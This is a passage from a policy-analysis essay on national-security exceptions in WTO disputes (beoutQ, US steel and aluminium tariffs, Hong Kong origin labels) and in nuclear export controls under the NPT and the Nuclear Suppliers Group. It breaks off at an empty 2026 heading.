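The panel found, however, that the exception did not cover the refusal to prosecute beoutQ, because the refusal had no logical connection to the policy of ending contact with Qataris. Saudi prosecutors could have charged the pirates without dealing with beIN or any other Qatari. The piracy also harmed companies in countries that had no part in the quarrel, and Brazil told the panel that it could not see how allowing the piracy protected anyone's security.

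The panel did not rule on Qatar's equal-treatment claims because it had already found breaches of other rules. But it said in a footnote that the security exception would also cover any violation of the relevant parts of TRIPS, including national treatment and most-favoured-nation treatment, that arose from the anti-sympathy measures. Saudi Arabia could therefore deny Qataris the legal help available to everyone else, as long as it did so as part of breaking off relations with Qatar.

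Qatar and Saudi Arabia each presented the ruling as a victory. Qatar's Ministry of Commerce and Industry, in *Saudi Arabia found in breach of World Trade Organization obligations*, welcomed it as a finding that Saudi Arabia had failed to protect intellectual property. The Saudi Gazette, in *Saudi Arabia committed to fighting copyright piracy*, reported that the panel had "fully accepted" the Saudi security defence and had not found that any pirate was based in the kingdom. Qatar's account is more accurate, though it plays down the Saudi success on the anti-sympathy measures. The panel rejected the defence for beoutQ and found enough evidence to presume that people or companies under Saudi jurisdiction ran the service.

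The panel recommended that Saudi Arabia comply with TRIPS. According to *Saudi Arabia appeals panel report regarding intellectual property measures* (antidumping.vn, 2020), Saudi Arabia appealed on 28 July 2020 to the WTO's Appellate Body, which could not hear the case because members had not agreed on how to fill its vacancies. The appeal prevented members from adopting the report, so the recommendation never became binding. Saudi Arabia and Qatar restored relations in January 2021 and ended the dispute the following year.

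### Whether the panels read "it considers" too narrowly

Russia and the United States argued that the panels had taken a decision that belongs to governments. The first panel replied that a list would serve no purpose if each government could interpret it for itself.

That answers the American position well but Canada's less well. Canada would have required a government invoking the exception to show, to a low standard, that it honestly believed there was an emergency. The list would then still limit what governments could claim. Sweden, for example, would have struggled to show that it honestly believed its footwear imports in 1975 amounted to an emergency in international relations. The two approaches give the same result when there is open conflict, but differ when a government sincerely believes there is an emergency and nobody else does.

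The American claim that no legal criteria exist is harder to defend after these cases. The panels compared dates, read UN resolutions and looked at whether states had broken off relations, all ordinary tasks for a court. The United Arab Emirates, which had also broken with Qatar, objected that the plausibility requirement does not appear in the text of the exception. The panels took it from the duty to perform treaties in good faith, which applies to every treaty. That duty justifies some check but does not determine how strict it should be.

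### Whether the test is too lenient

The opposite complaint is that almost any government in a political crisis would pass the panel's test. Crivelli and Pinchis-Paulsen argue that Russia's economic motives cast doubt on its good faith and on the plausibility of the bans as security measures. There is evidence of such motives. According to press reports from October 2015, a few months before the main restrictions, Russia's prime minister said that Ukraine could not belong to free-trade areas with both Russia and the EU. Russia feared that European goods would enter the country disguised as Ukrainian ones, which is a customs problem. The panel's approach allows a government to have such commercial motives as long as a security motive is also plausible.

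The Saudi ruling lowered the requirements further in one respect, because the panel counted a government's own accusations as evidence of the emergency. Even the United Arab Emirates, which supported Saudi Arabia, called the plausibility requirement "a very low bar".

Defenders of the test can point to the beoutQ case, where Saudi Arabia was in a real crisis but the panel still refused to excuse its failure to act on piracy, which had no connection with that crisis. A stricter test would also require trade specialists to tell a government in an armed conflict which of its border controls it needed, and the government would probably ignore them.

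Still, beoutQ is only one example, and Saudi Arabia made little effort to defend itself on this point. It refused to engage with Qatar in the proceedings and never explained how failing to act against the pirates improved anyone's security. It might have argued that piracy weakened Qatar by taking revenue from a major Qatari company. The harm to rights holders in other countries would have counted against that argument, but a panel applying such a low standard might have accepted it.

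This leniency especially affects equal treatment. Neither panel examined how the government treated other countries in the same position, as a panel can under Article XX, and the four questions do not require a panel to do so. Once there is an emergency between two states, one may treat the other worse than other countries in any way that plausibly relates to the dispute. The panels also set no time limit. The Saudi emergency was three years old in June 2020, and the second panel did not think the two countries' cooperation in other forums had ended it.

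### Rivalry without a crisis

In both disputes, relations had visibly collapsed. The test is much harder to apply to the router ban described earlier if the importing country and country B keep their embassies open and trade normally but compete for technological leadership. Economic rivalry alone would not be an emergency under the first panel's definition. But a fear of spying through routers could well be a defence interest. "Heightened tension" between two rival powers may also last for decades, and neither panel said how much tension is enough.

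Crivelli and Pinchis-Paulsen leave open whether panels should apply a stricter test to disputes far from armed conflict. The first panel required governments in such disputes to describe their interests more precisely, but it did not say that the measure must also be more closely linked to those interests. A government could therefore explain its router ban in more detail and still face the same low standard of plausibility.

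One reply is that the panels did answer that rivalry is not enough. The drafters meant to exclude economic emergencies. A government that wants to shelter an industry from a competitor can negotiate for permission or offer compensation. It may also be able to use the heading on military supplies, which requires no emergency and neither panel had to interpret.

This reply works best if governments can tell commercial interests from security interests, but they increasingly say they cannot. Crivelli and Pinchis-Paulsen quote the economist Thomas Schelling's 1971 remark that "trade policy is national security policy". A government that believes this will see a rival's lead in an important technology as a threat in itself, even when relations are calm. It could then act in good faith and still lose under the panels' definition, and it would have little reason to accept the ruling. In 2022, when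 WTO panels ruled on American steel and aluminium tariffs, they had to apply the exception for the first time without a rupture like those in Ukraine and the Gulf.

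## United States tariffs on steel and aluminium

The United States used Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962 to impose the tariffs that the 2022 panels reviewed. This law lets the president restrict imports of a product without a vote in Congress if the Commerce Department finds that they "threaten to impair" national security. It directs officials to consider whether foreign competition is weakening the American economy, as well as the needs of the armed forces. As Pinchis-Paulsen, Saggi and Mavroidis explain in *The National Security Exception at the WTO* (2024), the department includes in national security the welfare of industries critical to the minimum operations of the economy and the government, even if national defence does not require them.

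The department's January 2018 report on steel, which Raja (2022) summarises in *US duties on steel and aluminium products held WTO-illegal*, began by noting that the armed forces and critical infrastructure need steel. It then listed signs that imports were hurting American steelmakers, including closed mills, falling employment and lost contracts. It concluded that the industry was losing capacity the country would need in an emergency, and that excess capacity abroad, especially in China, would make the problem worse. The department recommended tariffs or quotas large enough for American mills to run at about 80 per cent of capacity. Steel mills were then running at under 75 per cent and aluminium smelters at under 45 per cent.

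Only the beginning of this argument is about defence. The rest would apply to almost any industry that was losing sales to imports and also supplied the armed forces or a power grid. Sweden made much the same argument about shoes in 1975.

In a memo to the Commerce Department in early 2018, Defense Secretary James Mattis wrote that the military needed only about 3 per cent each of American steel and aluminium production. He agreed with Commerce that unfairly traded imports harmed national security, but he did not think that imports were keeping the armed forces from getting the metal they needed, and he worried about how tariffs would affect allies.

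### Different rates for different countries

On 8 March 2018, President Trump imposed tariffs of 25 per cent on steel and 10 per cent on aluminium. He exempted Canada and Mexico and invited any country with a security relationship with the United States to negotiate an alternative. Australia obtained an exemption. Argentina, Brazil and South Korea avoided the tariffs by accepting quotas. Canada and Mexico lost their exemptions for a time, and the tariff on Turkish steel rose to 50 per cent.

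A uniform tariff would have broken the American promise to keep duties below agreed ceilings, but would have treated all foreign suppliers alike. The exemptions also broke most-favoured-nation (MFN) treatment. The United States itself described the duties as imposed "on a non-MFN basis" in its *U.S. Oral Closing Statement* (2021) to the panel hearing China's complaint.

There can be a good security reason to favour some suppliers, because a country preparing for war has less to fear from depending on an ally's steel than on a rival's. But steel from Norway, a NATO member, faced the full tariff, while steel from Argentina and Brazil, which are not members, did not. The exemptions are also hard to reconcile with the Commerce Department's reasoning, because a tonne of Australian steel displaces as much American steel as a tonne from anywhere else.

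### Why excess capacity was not an emergency

China, Norway, Switzerland and Türkiye each brought a complaint, and the same three panellists decided all four cases in nearly identical reports of 9 December 2022. In China's case, the WTO (2022) panel found that the tariffs exceeded the agreed ceilings and that the exemptions violated most-favoured-nation treatment. In the other three cases, the panels also found the quotas unlawful.

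The United States relied entirely on Article XXI and argued that no panel could review its use. It was vague about which of the article's three sets of circumstances applied. In November 2019 it told the panel in the Swiss case that the public evidence most naturally fitted heading (iii), on war and emergencies. In January 2021 it argued that "any and all" of the three were present.

Heading (ii), on military supplies, has the advantage of covering peacetime preparation, and it would plainly protect steel for warships. But to use it for these tariffs, the United States would have had to connect all the steel it was taxing with the supply of a military establishment, and the Mattis memo would have made that very difficult.

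The United States argued that an emergency could be economic. It defined an emergency as a dangerous situation between nations that arises unexpectedly and needs urgent attention. It said that steel-producing countries had tried and failed to reduce excess capacity together, and that further delay might damage the American steel industry beyond repair.

The panels found that an emergency in international relations must be comparable in gravity to war. They set aside the evidence on closed mills and lost jobs because it described conditions inside the United States. The remaining evidence concerned international reactions. In 2018, for example, leaders of the G7, a group of large advanced economies, had stressed the need to avoid excess capacity and urged governments to carry out the recommendations of a forum on steel. The panels concluded that governments were worried about a shared economic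 problem, but that there was no emergency in their relations with each other.

Some security tariffs on metals may still be justified. In 2023 the Biden administration raised the tariff on Russian aluminium to 200 per cent in response to the war in Ukraine, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Section 232 Tariffs on Steel and Aluminum* (2026). That tariff would probably pass the test from the 2019 Russian case, because it targeted a named adversary and responded to a war.

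### Whether tariffs were the right instrument

The panels found no emergency, so they never asked whether the tariffs could plausibly serve American security. Pinchis-Paulsen, Saggi and Mavroidis think this is a weakness in the panels' approach, which deals mainly with when a government may act and little with how. Their own answer depends on what the government wants to achieve.

Suppose domestic firms produce p/2 units of steel at a price of p, and buyers want a − p/2 units, where a is a constant reflecting the size of the market. A tariff of t raises the domestic price by t. Production therefore rises by t/2 and purchases fall by t/2, so imports fall by t. A subsidy of t per unit produced also raises production by t/2, but buyers still pay the world price and purchase as much as before, so imports fall by only t/2.

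The subsidy is the better way to increase domestic production, because it achieves the same increase as the tariff without charging buyers more. To reduce imports as much as the tariff does, however, the subsidy has to be twice as large, and the tariff costs the country as a whole less.

The Commerce Department wanted to increase domestic production and reduce dependence on imports. Its numerical target, 80 per cent of capacity, was for production, which is a reason to prefer a subsidy. A subsidy would also have avoided discriminating between exporting countries. The department's concern about dependence on imports is a reason to prefer a tariff, though depending on Canada is less dangerous than depending on a possible enemy.

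The results for aluminium have been poor. In *The Aluminum Industry's New Tariff Study Argues Against Itself*, the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that generally opposes tariffs, uses the industry's own figures to dispute its case for them. The United States produced about 670,000 tons of primary aluminium in 2025, about 10 per cent less than in 2017. After the 2018 tariffs, smelters' capacity use rose to only 61 per cent. Output might have fallen further without the tariffs, and high electricity prices also hold back American smelters. Cato accepts a narrow security case for high-purity aluminium, which military hardware needs and no smelter in a NATO country can make, but a tariff on all aluminium goes far beyond that case.

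### The labels on goods from Hong Kong

Hong Kong is part of China but a separate member of the WTO. In June 2020, after mass protests in the territory, China introduced a national security law there. President Trump declared in July that Hong Kong was no longer autonomous enough for the United States to treat it differently from the rest of China, and in August the customs service announced that goods made there would have to be labelled "China". Little money was at stake for Hong Kong, and according to Chaisse and Olaoye, in their note *United States—Origin Marking Requirement* (2023), its commerce secretary said that the territory was suing mainly to uphold its status as a separate customs territory.

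The WTO (2022) panel on this complaint ruled on 21 December that the labelling rule treated Hong Kong's products worse than those of other countries. It then considered whether there was an emergency, a term it read slightly more broadly than the first panel had in 2019. It did not insist that an emergency always involve defence or military interests, but it required "a breakdown or near breakdown" in relations between states.

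The panel accepted that the United States and other governments were highly concerned about human rights in Hong Kong. But the United States had not broken off relations with Hong Kong or China. Its measures affected only some parts of its relationship with Hong Kong, and the panel had no evidence of measures against China itself.

The United States objected that this reasoning rewards extreme measures. In USTR's *Statements by the United States at the Meeting of the WTO Dispute Settlement Body* (2023), Ambassador María Pagán asked whether the United States would have needed "more numerous and severe actions" to justify this one. The question is a good one, because changing a label harms trade far less than imposing an embargo, but the embargo would be better evidence of an emergency. Pinchis-Paulsen, Saggi and Mavroidis similarly complain that the panels have left no room for security measures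 in situations between normal relations and near-total rupture.

The objection does not show that the labelling rule should have been upheld. US customs officials had explained in a letter that the old label might mislead buyers about where a product came from, which is a consumer-protection reason. The new label does not seem to have made anyone in the United States safer. A panel could have assumed that there was an emergency and still rejected the rule as an implausible response to it, much as the Saudi panel rejected the failure to prosecute beoutQ. That would have been a better ground for the ruling because it would not have penalised the United States for its restraint.

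### Appeals that nobody could hear

An appeal to the Appellate Body keeps a panel's report from becoming binding, as happened in the Saudi case. According to *The WTO Panel Report on Chinese Tariffs*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, the Appellate Body stopped working in December 2019 because the United States had refused since 2016 to agree to any new members. A government that loses before a panel can therefore block the report indefinitely by appealing.

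In January 2023 the United States appealed against the rulings. It had announced that it would keep the tariffs and the labels regardless of the rulings, as FX Empire and Semafor reported in December. Pagán said the appeal was not a request for the WTO to re-examine American security decisions.

Adopted rulings could not have forced the United States to lift the tariffs, but they would have started a process that ends with the winning side being allowed to withdraw trade concessions in return. The appeals prevented the rulings from being adopted. By blocking appointments to the Appellate Body for its own reasons, the United States had also enabled every other member to block rulings by appealing them.

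Some governments had retaliated without waiting for WTO permission. China imposed extra duties of 15 to 25 per cent on various American goods. It argued that the American tariffs were really safeguards, which are temporary restrictions to protect an industry from a surge in imports. WTO rules let exporting countries respond to a safeguard by withdrawing concessions of equivalent value, sometimes after a waiting period.

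The 2022 panels had rejected the classification of the tariffs as safeguards. They reasoned that the United States had imposed the tariffs "pursuant to" Article XXI, so the rules on safeguards did not apply, even though Article XXI did not justify the tariffs. In August 2023 another panel applied the same reasoning and ruled against China's retaliation.

As a result, a government can take away its partners' quickest lawful response by presenting a tariff as a security measure, even if its security defence later fails. Pinchis-Paulsen, Saggi and Mavroidis think the panels confused the instrument with the reason for using it. In their view, the panels should have classified the tariff by how it worked and considered security only as a possible justification.

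The USTR (2023) overstated the August ruling in welcoming it as recognition that US tariffs "are security measures". *The Conundrum of the Essential Security Exception* points out that the panel accepted only that the tariffs had security aims as the United States defined them, and that it agreed with the earlier finding that Article XXI did not excuse them. China then appealed too, so the United States could not enforce the ruling it had won.

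### From two metals to cars, medicines and timber

The Biden administration kept the tariffs, and the second Trump administration expanded them. In March 2025 it ended every country exemption and raised the aluminium rate to 25 per cent. President Trump said the exemptions had undermined the tariffs' objectives, which came close to admitting that treating countries differently had not served those objectives. In June the tariffs on both metals rose to 50 per cent, except for British steel and aluminium, which stayed at 25 per cent under a trade deal.

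The United States also extended the tariffs to goods that contain the metals. In 2020 the first Trump administration added 13 product codes for such goods. In August 2025 the Commerce Department added more than 400, after inviting American companies to propose additions. In April 2026 the second Trump administration dropped many products with little metal but began taxing most of the others on their full value, rather than just the value of the metal. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Strengthens Tariffs on Steel, Aluminum, and Copper Imports* (2026) presents the changes as a more effective response to a national-security threat. Four months later the Commerce Department proposed another 14 additions, which, according to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, included floor safes and brass-wind musical instruments.

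The expansion beyond metals has been larger still. In 2018, Section 232 tariffs applied only to steel and aluminium. By September 2026, *A Guide to Trump's Section 232 Tariffs, in Maps*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, listed 13 kinds of goods: steel, aluminium, buses, cars and car parts, copper, drones, furniture, lumber, pharmaceuticals, polysilicon, semiconductors, timber and trucks. The administration was investigating six more.

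The trade involved has grown accordingly. Imports of steel and aluminium, excluding products made from them, were worth about $50 billion in 2024, the last full year before the increases. The Council on Foreign Relations puts annual imports of cars and car parts alone at more than $640 billion, nearly 13 times as much. That figure shows how much trade the security finding covers, not how much tax it raises, since some of those imports pay reduced rates.

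Discrimination between countries has returned as well. The tariff on cars from Japan, South Korea and the European Union is 15 per cent instead of the usual 25. The tariff on certain industrial equipment is capped at 15 per cent for 11 trading partners, so it is lower for a bulldozer from Ecuador than for one from Norway. Canada is an American ally and supplied half of American aluminium imports in 2024, but its metal is subject to the 50 per cent rate. These differences make more sense as the results of trade bargaining than as measures of danger, which would require Canada to be a greater threat than most of the countries with lower rates.

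South Korea's treatment shows how the official reasons for the tariffs have shifted. South Korea was exempt under a quota in 2018, but its steel now faces a 50 per cent tariff. In October 2026 the White House trade adviser Peter Navarro accused it of "inundating" the American market with subsidised steel and with Chinese steel shipped through Korea, as The Korea Times reported in *White House official accuses S. Korea of flooding US with subsidized steel* (2026). These are ordinary trade complaints, which governments can address with trade remedies. The United States is now using one such remedy against excess capacity. In November it proposed tariffs on 14 economies under Section 301, a separate law on unfair foreign trade practices, though most steel already subject to Section 232 would be exempt, according to SteelOrbis' *US excludes most steel products from proposed Section 301 tariffs*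 (2026).

Some recent security findings have led to negotiations instead of tariffs. On 28 October 2026 President Trump determined that imports of robots and industrial machinery threatened national security. He imposed no tariff, but ordered talks with trading partners and asked for a progress report within 180 days. The Vanguard USA's *Trump picks trade talks over tariffs on robotics imports* (2026) describes this as the third such outcome in three months, after aircraft and wind turbines. Some of the concerns are plausible. According to Mayer Brown, a law firm, the Commerce Department found that machinery from certain foreign companies could expose sensitive data. But Trump's determination covers imports from every country, including those whose machines raise no such concern, and American negotiators can use the threat of a tariff against all of them.

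In February 2026, the US Supreme Court held in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, a 1977 law that President Trump had used to impose tariffs on most countries, does not authorise tariffs. The decision did not concern Section 232. If anything, it made Section 232 more useful to an administration that wants high tariffs, because a security finding about a product is one of the remaining ways to impose them.

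### The American case against review

The American position has been the same under both parties. Pagán, who represented the Biden administration, told the WTO's members that the United States would "not cede decision-making over its essential security to WTO panels". In the Hong Kong case, U.S. lawyers had argued in their *U.S. Oral Opening Statement* (2021) that each member's judgment of its own security is inherently political and subjective.

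This view is persuasive as a prediction. No US administration has shown any sign of complying with a panel ruling on security, and other powerful states would probably behave the same way. A ruling that its target is certain to ignore may weaken respect for the WTO's other rulings. Intelligence about a threat may also be too sensitive to share with a panel of three trade specialists.

Pagán's best argument was that a country may act too late if it has to wait for an emergency as grave as war. Governments try to deter wars and prepare for them, and a steel industry takes years to rebuild. The drafters partly provided for this in heading (ii), which lets a government prepare in peacetime by restricting trade that supplies a military establishment. It does not let a government protect its whole economy on the ground that a strong economy is useful in war. The United States is asking for that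 wider freedom, which its own delegate argued against in 1947.

Other countries would have the same freedom. *The Conundrum of the Essential Security Exception* observes that China could ban exports of rare earths, which many advanced technologies require, and be immune from challenge once it cited security. The paper also notes that the United States strongly objects when WTO members judge their own claims to be developing countries, a status that entitles them to easier terms.

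The United States also argues that injured partners do not need a ruling on security, because they can restore the balance through a non-violation complaint while the measure stays in place. Rebalancing is more promising here than it was for Nicaragua, which had no trade with the United States left to restrict. Canada still buys a great deal from the United States, and in 2025 it had 25 per cent tariffs on C$15.6 billion of American steel and aluminium. It later doubled those tariffs in a dispute over other American tariffs.

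Large economies can retaliate like this without anyone's permission, but retaliation is less useful to small ones, whose markets matter little to the United States. The lawful route, a non-violation complaint, has problems for economies of any size. It also requires a panel, and the losing government could appeal the panel's report to the same empty Appellate Body. *The Conundrum of the Essential Security Exception* adds that a government invoking security would probably claim to owe little or nothing, so the parties would end up litigating the amount. When China and Türkiye retaliated, the United States called their measures illegal. Its offer of rebalancing is less credible because it has accepted no such measures.

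In 2023 the United States announced that it would seek an authoritative interpretation of Article XXI, which three-quarters of the WTO's members can adopt. The rules do not allow members to use this procedure to amend a treaty, and *The Conundrum of the Essential Security Exception* argues that the American reading departs so far from the text that it would need a formal amendment. The Trump administration rejected most-favoured-nation treatment as outdated in December 2025, and still requested the interpretation in its 2026 reform proposal. If members accepted both positions, a country in Norway's position could no longer complain that others pay lower tariffs or that there is no emergency. It would depend entirely on compensation, which the current administration has not clearly promised.

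## Nuclear technology and the promise of access without discrimination

Trade law gives little help to a country that cannot buy reactor fuel, because the first heading of Article XXI lets an exporter withhold fissionable materials even in peacetime. Such a country would rely instead on the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968 and now has 191 parties. The machines that make reactor fuel can also make material for a bomb, and the NPT is the best-known attempt to share such a dangerous technology widely.

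The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty divides its parties into two classes. The nuclear-weapon states are those that exploded a nuclear device before 1967: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Every other party gives up nuclear weapons and in return gets a right to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise of negotiations on disarmament.

### A right that contains its own limit

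Under Article IV of the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, as published by the UN's disarmament office, nothing in the treaty affects the parties' "inalienable right" to develop nuclear energy for peaceful purposes "without discrimination and in conformity with Articles I and II". Article I forbids nuclear-weapon states to hand over nuclear weapons or help any other state make them, and Article II forbids the other parties to make or acquire them. Article IV also commits all parties to facilitate "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information for peaceful use.

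Article XXI of the GATT and Article IV of the NPT open with almost the same formula, but in the GATT it protects a government's security measures from the trade rules. In the NPT it protects the right to nuclear energy from the treaty's security rules, and only for parties that obey them. An exporter therefore needs no security exception to refuse a government that is building a bomb, because that government has no right to the technology. Henckels thinks all exceptions should work in much this way, as limits on the promise itself. Because the right depends on compliance, a dispute under Article IV is about whether the buyer's nuclear programme is peaceful, whereas in a trade dispute the government imposing a ban has to justify it.

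Article III of the Non-Proliferation Treaty requires each party without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards on all nuclear material in its peaceful activities. Under these safeguards, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects and accounts for the material to verify that none is diverted to weapons. No party may supply such material, or equipment specially designed to process it, to a state without nuclear weapons unless safeguards apply. The inspections must respect Article IV and avoid hampering economic development. The treaty does not require nuclear-weapon states to accept inspection, so "without discrimination" in Article IV cannot mean that all parties have the same obligations.

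The treaty's withdrawal clause is its closest equivalent to a self-judging clause. A party may withdraw if "it decides" that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. It must give the other parties and the UN Security Council three months' notice and describe those events. Article XXI requires less of a government imposing an embargo.

The treaty does not settle whether the right to peaceful nuclear energy covers uranium enrichment, which raises the share of the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, or reprocessing, which extracts plutonium from used fuel. Both can serve power stations or weapons. Pandey (2026), in *Will the 2026 NPT Rev Con Resolve the 'Inalienable Right'*, notes that Article IV neither recognises a right to enrich uranium nor prohibits enrichment. Iran claims a right to every step of fuel production, while the United States told the treaty's 2005 review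 conference that the right is not unconditional. The treaty also does not settle who decides whether a programme is peaceful. The IAEA can report what its inspectors find, but the treaty has no court and no procedure for a buyer who thinks a supplier has wrongly refused to sell.

### The suppliers write their own rules

Exporting countries filled these gaps themselves. At first they only interpreted a condition that the parties had already accepted. According to a United Nations (2000) document, 15 of them, known as the Zangger Committee, met in Vienna between 1971 and 1974 to agree on what counted as "especially designed" equipment, a phrase the treaty does not define.

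In May 1974 India, which had not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, exploded a nuclear device. According to Reitmann's *The Nuclear Suppliers Group* (2025), India had extracted the plutonium from a Canadian-supplied reactor that used American heavy water. The next year, seven major suppliers began meeting in London and became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. They wanted to include France, an important exporter that was also outside the treaty. French diplomats, in documents described by the Wilson Center, warned that restricting sensitive exports to unstable countries carried "political dangers". France joined anyway, and according to the National Security Archive's *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative* (2014), it helped limit the first guidelines to what every member would accept.

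The Nuclear Suppliers Group tightened its rules after inspectors discovered Iraq's secret weapons programme. Iraq was a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, so membership was evidently no proof of peaceful intent. In 1992 the group added controls on dual-use goods, such as certain pumps and lasers, and began to require "full-scope" safeguards, meaning inspection of all of a buyer's peaceful nuclear activities rather than only the goods it was buying. The treaty's members already had to accept such inspection, so the safeguards requirement mainly affected countries outside the treaty, such as India and Pakistan.

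Members are also affected by a principle that the Nuclear Suppliers Group adopted in 1994. Under the group's *Guidelines for Nuclear Transfers* (2023), governments should authorise an export "only when they are satisfied" that it would not contribute to the spread of nuclear weapons. Doubt is therefore enough to refuse an export, whereas the exporter in the GATT drafters' iron-ore example first had to be satisfied of a military purpose.

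Each of the group's 48 governments decides on its own export licences. The guidelines are not legally binding, and any change to them needs unanimous consent. Governments may also add their own conditions. The group does not check how its members apply the guidelines, and a country that cannot get a licence has no vote on the rules and no right of appeal. One refusal may lead to others, because a government considering a sale that another member has denied is supposed to consult that member first.

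The group has just as little control over a member that sells too freely. Its guidelines allow supply without full-scope safeguards when a reactor's safety depends on it, or when the supply agreement predates the 1992 rule. Russia used both exceptions to sell nuclear fuel and equipment to India between the late 1990s and 2007. Reitmann reports that other members found little evidence of a safety problem and thought the older agreement contained no concrete promise to supply anything. Members raised similar complaints in 2004, when China used an earlier agreement to justify selling reactors to Pakistan, but they could not block either country's sales.

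### An exemption for India

In September 2008, the Nuclear Suppliers Group accepted an American proposal to exempt India from its requirement for full-scope safeguards. India had agreed to separate its civilian plants from its military ones, open the civilian plants to IAEA inspection and adopt the group's export rules. It also said it would continue its voluntary moratorium on nuclear tests. The *Text of the India-related waiver by the Nuclear Suppliers' Group (NSG)* (2008) allows exports to India for peaceful use in inspected civilian plants, although India kept its weapons and did not join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

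The peace organisation WILPF condemned the decision as a violation of the NPT and accused the United States of strong-arming six governments that had opposed it. Any of the six could have blocked the waiver, since the group works by consensus. The legal charge depends on reading Article III as requiring inspection of all peaceful nuclear activities in the buyer's country. Suppliers had not insisted on that before 1992, which weakens the charge. The complaint about fairness is stronger, because countries that had renounced nuclear weapons and opened all their nuclear material to inspection now saw a country with nuclear weapons obtain reactors and fuel while opening only part of its programme.

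The suppliers' waiver also named India instead of setting a general test that Pakistan, for instance, could try to meet. Under most-favoured-nation treatment, other countries could have claimed the same terms. Defenders of the waiver can reply that it brought more Indian plants under inspection than isolating India had.

### The 2011 criteria

Suppliers had long promised "restraint" in exporting enrichment and reprocessing technology, without saying exactly who could have it. They agreed on criteria at Noordwijk in the Netherlands in June 2011. The buyer must:

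- belong to the NPT and comply with it fully;
- not be the subject of an unresolved IAEA report of a serious safeguards breach;
- follow the group's export rules;
- promise the supplier peaceful use and permanent safeguards;
- meet standards for safety and physical protection.

The buyer must also accept the Additional Protocol, which gives the IAEA more power to look for undeclared activities, or have suitable alternative safeguards in the meantime.

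That alternative was controversial. Argentina and Brazil, both members of the group, had a joint inspection agency but had not accepted the protocol. Some governments and IAEA officials objected to treating the agency as equivalent to the protocol (Carnegie Endowment, 2011). South Africa objected to requiring the protocol, because the treaty leaves countries free to decline it, and was the last government to consent. The compromise supports the critics' charge that exporters wrote the rules for themselves, since members could negotiate an alternative to a condition they found awkward, while non-members had to accept the result.

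The White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary on New Rules on Sensitive Nuclear Trade* (2011) welcomed the criteria as limiting transfers to countries that meet their non-proliferation obligations. Published criteria make it easier for buyers to know what is required and for outsiders to notice favouritism. But meeting the criteria does not guarantee a sale, because suppliers may also consider "any relevant factors" at their national discretion. Suppliers should also normally sell enrichment plants on terms that prevent the buyer from copying them. The guidelines state that these arrangements must be consistent with Article IV, but the suppliers judge whether they are.

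India could not meet the first criterion. But the 2008 waiver had left exports of enrichment and reprocessing technology subject to the two paragraphs that the suppliers rewrote in 2011. The Hindu (2011) therefore overstated India's loss when it reported that the new rules would effectively nullify the waiver for this technology.

### Whether the exporters rewrote the bargain

Indonesia, speaking for the treaty's non-aligned members in May 2026, complained of "undue restrictions" through "non inclusive and targeted export control regimes". The Non-Aligned Movement's *Statement by The Delegation of the Republic of Indonesia* (2026) claims a sovereign right to a full national fuel cycle, which would include enrichment. It also demands a complete ban on nuclear exports to countries outside the treaty whose facilities are not under IAEA safeguards. These demands are consistent if access is the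 reward for joining. The non-aligned states want suppliers to be more generous to members and stricter with everyone else, and the India waiver did the opposite.

States that object to extra conditions on nuclear supply have good textual support. Article III of the Non-Proliferation Treaty makes safeguards the condition for supply, and it does not let exporters add requirements about a buyer's export-control record or limits on copying the technology. If a small group of exporters can keep adding conditions, a buyer can meet all its treaty obligations and still not get what it was promised.

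The suppliers reply that the treaty requires restraint. A Nuclear Suppliers Group (2026) presentation to the review conference that month described the guidelines as a "common, non-discriminatory standard" that complements inspection. The argument is most convincing for Russia and the United States, because Article I forbids nuclear-weapon states to assist "in any way" with another country's bomb. Article I does not bind Japan or Germany, whose exports are subject to the safeguards condition instead. Their case for restraint rests more on prudence. Inspectors can discover that a country has diverted uranium, but they cannot remove the enrichment plant, and the country can leave the treaty on three months' notice. A supplier that asks for permanent safeguards is trying to keep the plant under inspection even if the country leaves.

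Neither side can show that the treaty settles the matter. Article IV commits parties to facilitate "the fullest possible exchange," but it does not oblige every exporter to sell every item to every party. A refusal based on evidence about the buyer is easier to reconcile with Article IV than one based on an alliance or a commercial interest, but it can be hard to tell the reason for a refusal without outside review.

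### Did peaceful cooperation continue?

Export controls do not seem to have stopped ordinary nuclear trade. Reitmann cites two UN reviews from 2022, neither of which contained evidence that export controls unnecessarily hinder peaceful trade and development. In the same year, controls of all kinds covered 2 per cent of the European Union's exports, and governments denied 0.04 per cent of all exports, or about one-fiftieth of those covered. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Cooperation with India* notes that India has concluded numerous cooperation agreements since its exemption.

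The European figures cover all controlled goods, so they could hide a high refusal rate for nuclear equipment. They also leave out purchases that buyers never attempted because they expected a refusal. The suppliers say that nearly all their denials concerned countries with nuclear programmes outside safeguards. If that is true, treaty members in good standing have lost little, but outsiders cannot easily check because the group meets in private. The evidence also covers reactors and fuel better than enrichment technology, where the 2011 rules restrict even buyers that meet every criterion.

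### Inspection as the price of access

WTO panels had to judge security claims from documents and the parties' own statements. Nuclear suppliers can also draw on the findings of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects plants and measures material. A buyer can therefore answer suspicion by accepting inspections. Under its safeguards agreement with the IAEA, India will open its civilian plants to inspection "so as to facilitate full civil nuclear cooperation". This bargain resembles "trusted partner" access to AI models.

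Inspection can also make suppliers' decisions less arbitrary. If the IAEA's board finds that a country has broken its safeguards obligations, the guidelines call for the group to hold a special meeting within a month, and suppliers support suspending exports to that country. A refusal to export then rests on a public finding rather than on one exporter's intelligence or commercial interests.

But a good inspection record only makes a country eligible to receive nuclear exports, since an exporter can remain unsatisfied. Inspecting part of a country's programme proves less than inspecting all of it, and Reitmann notes criticism that nuclear material still passes between India's civilian and military facilities. The system also depends on inspectors being given access.

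### The dispute in 2026

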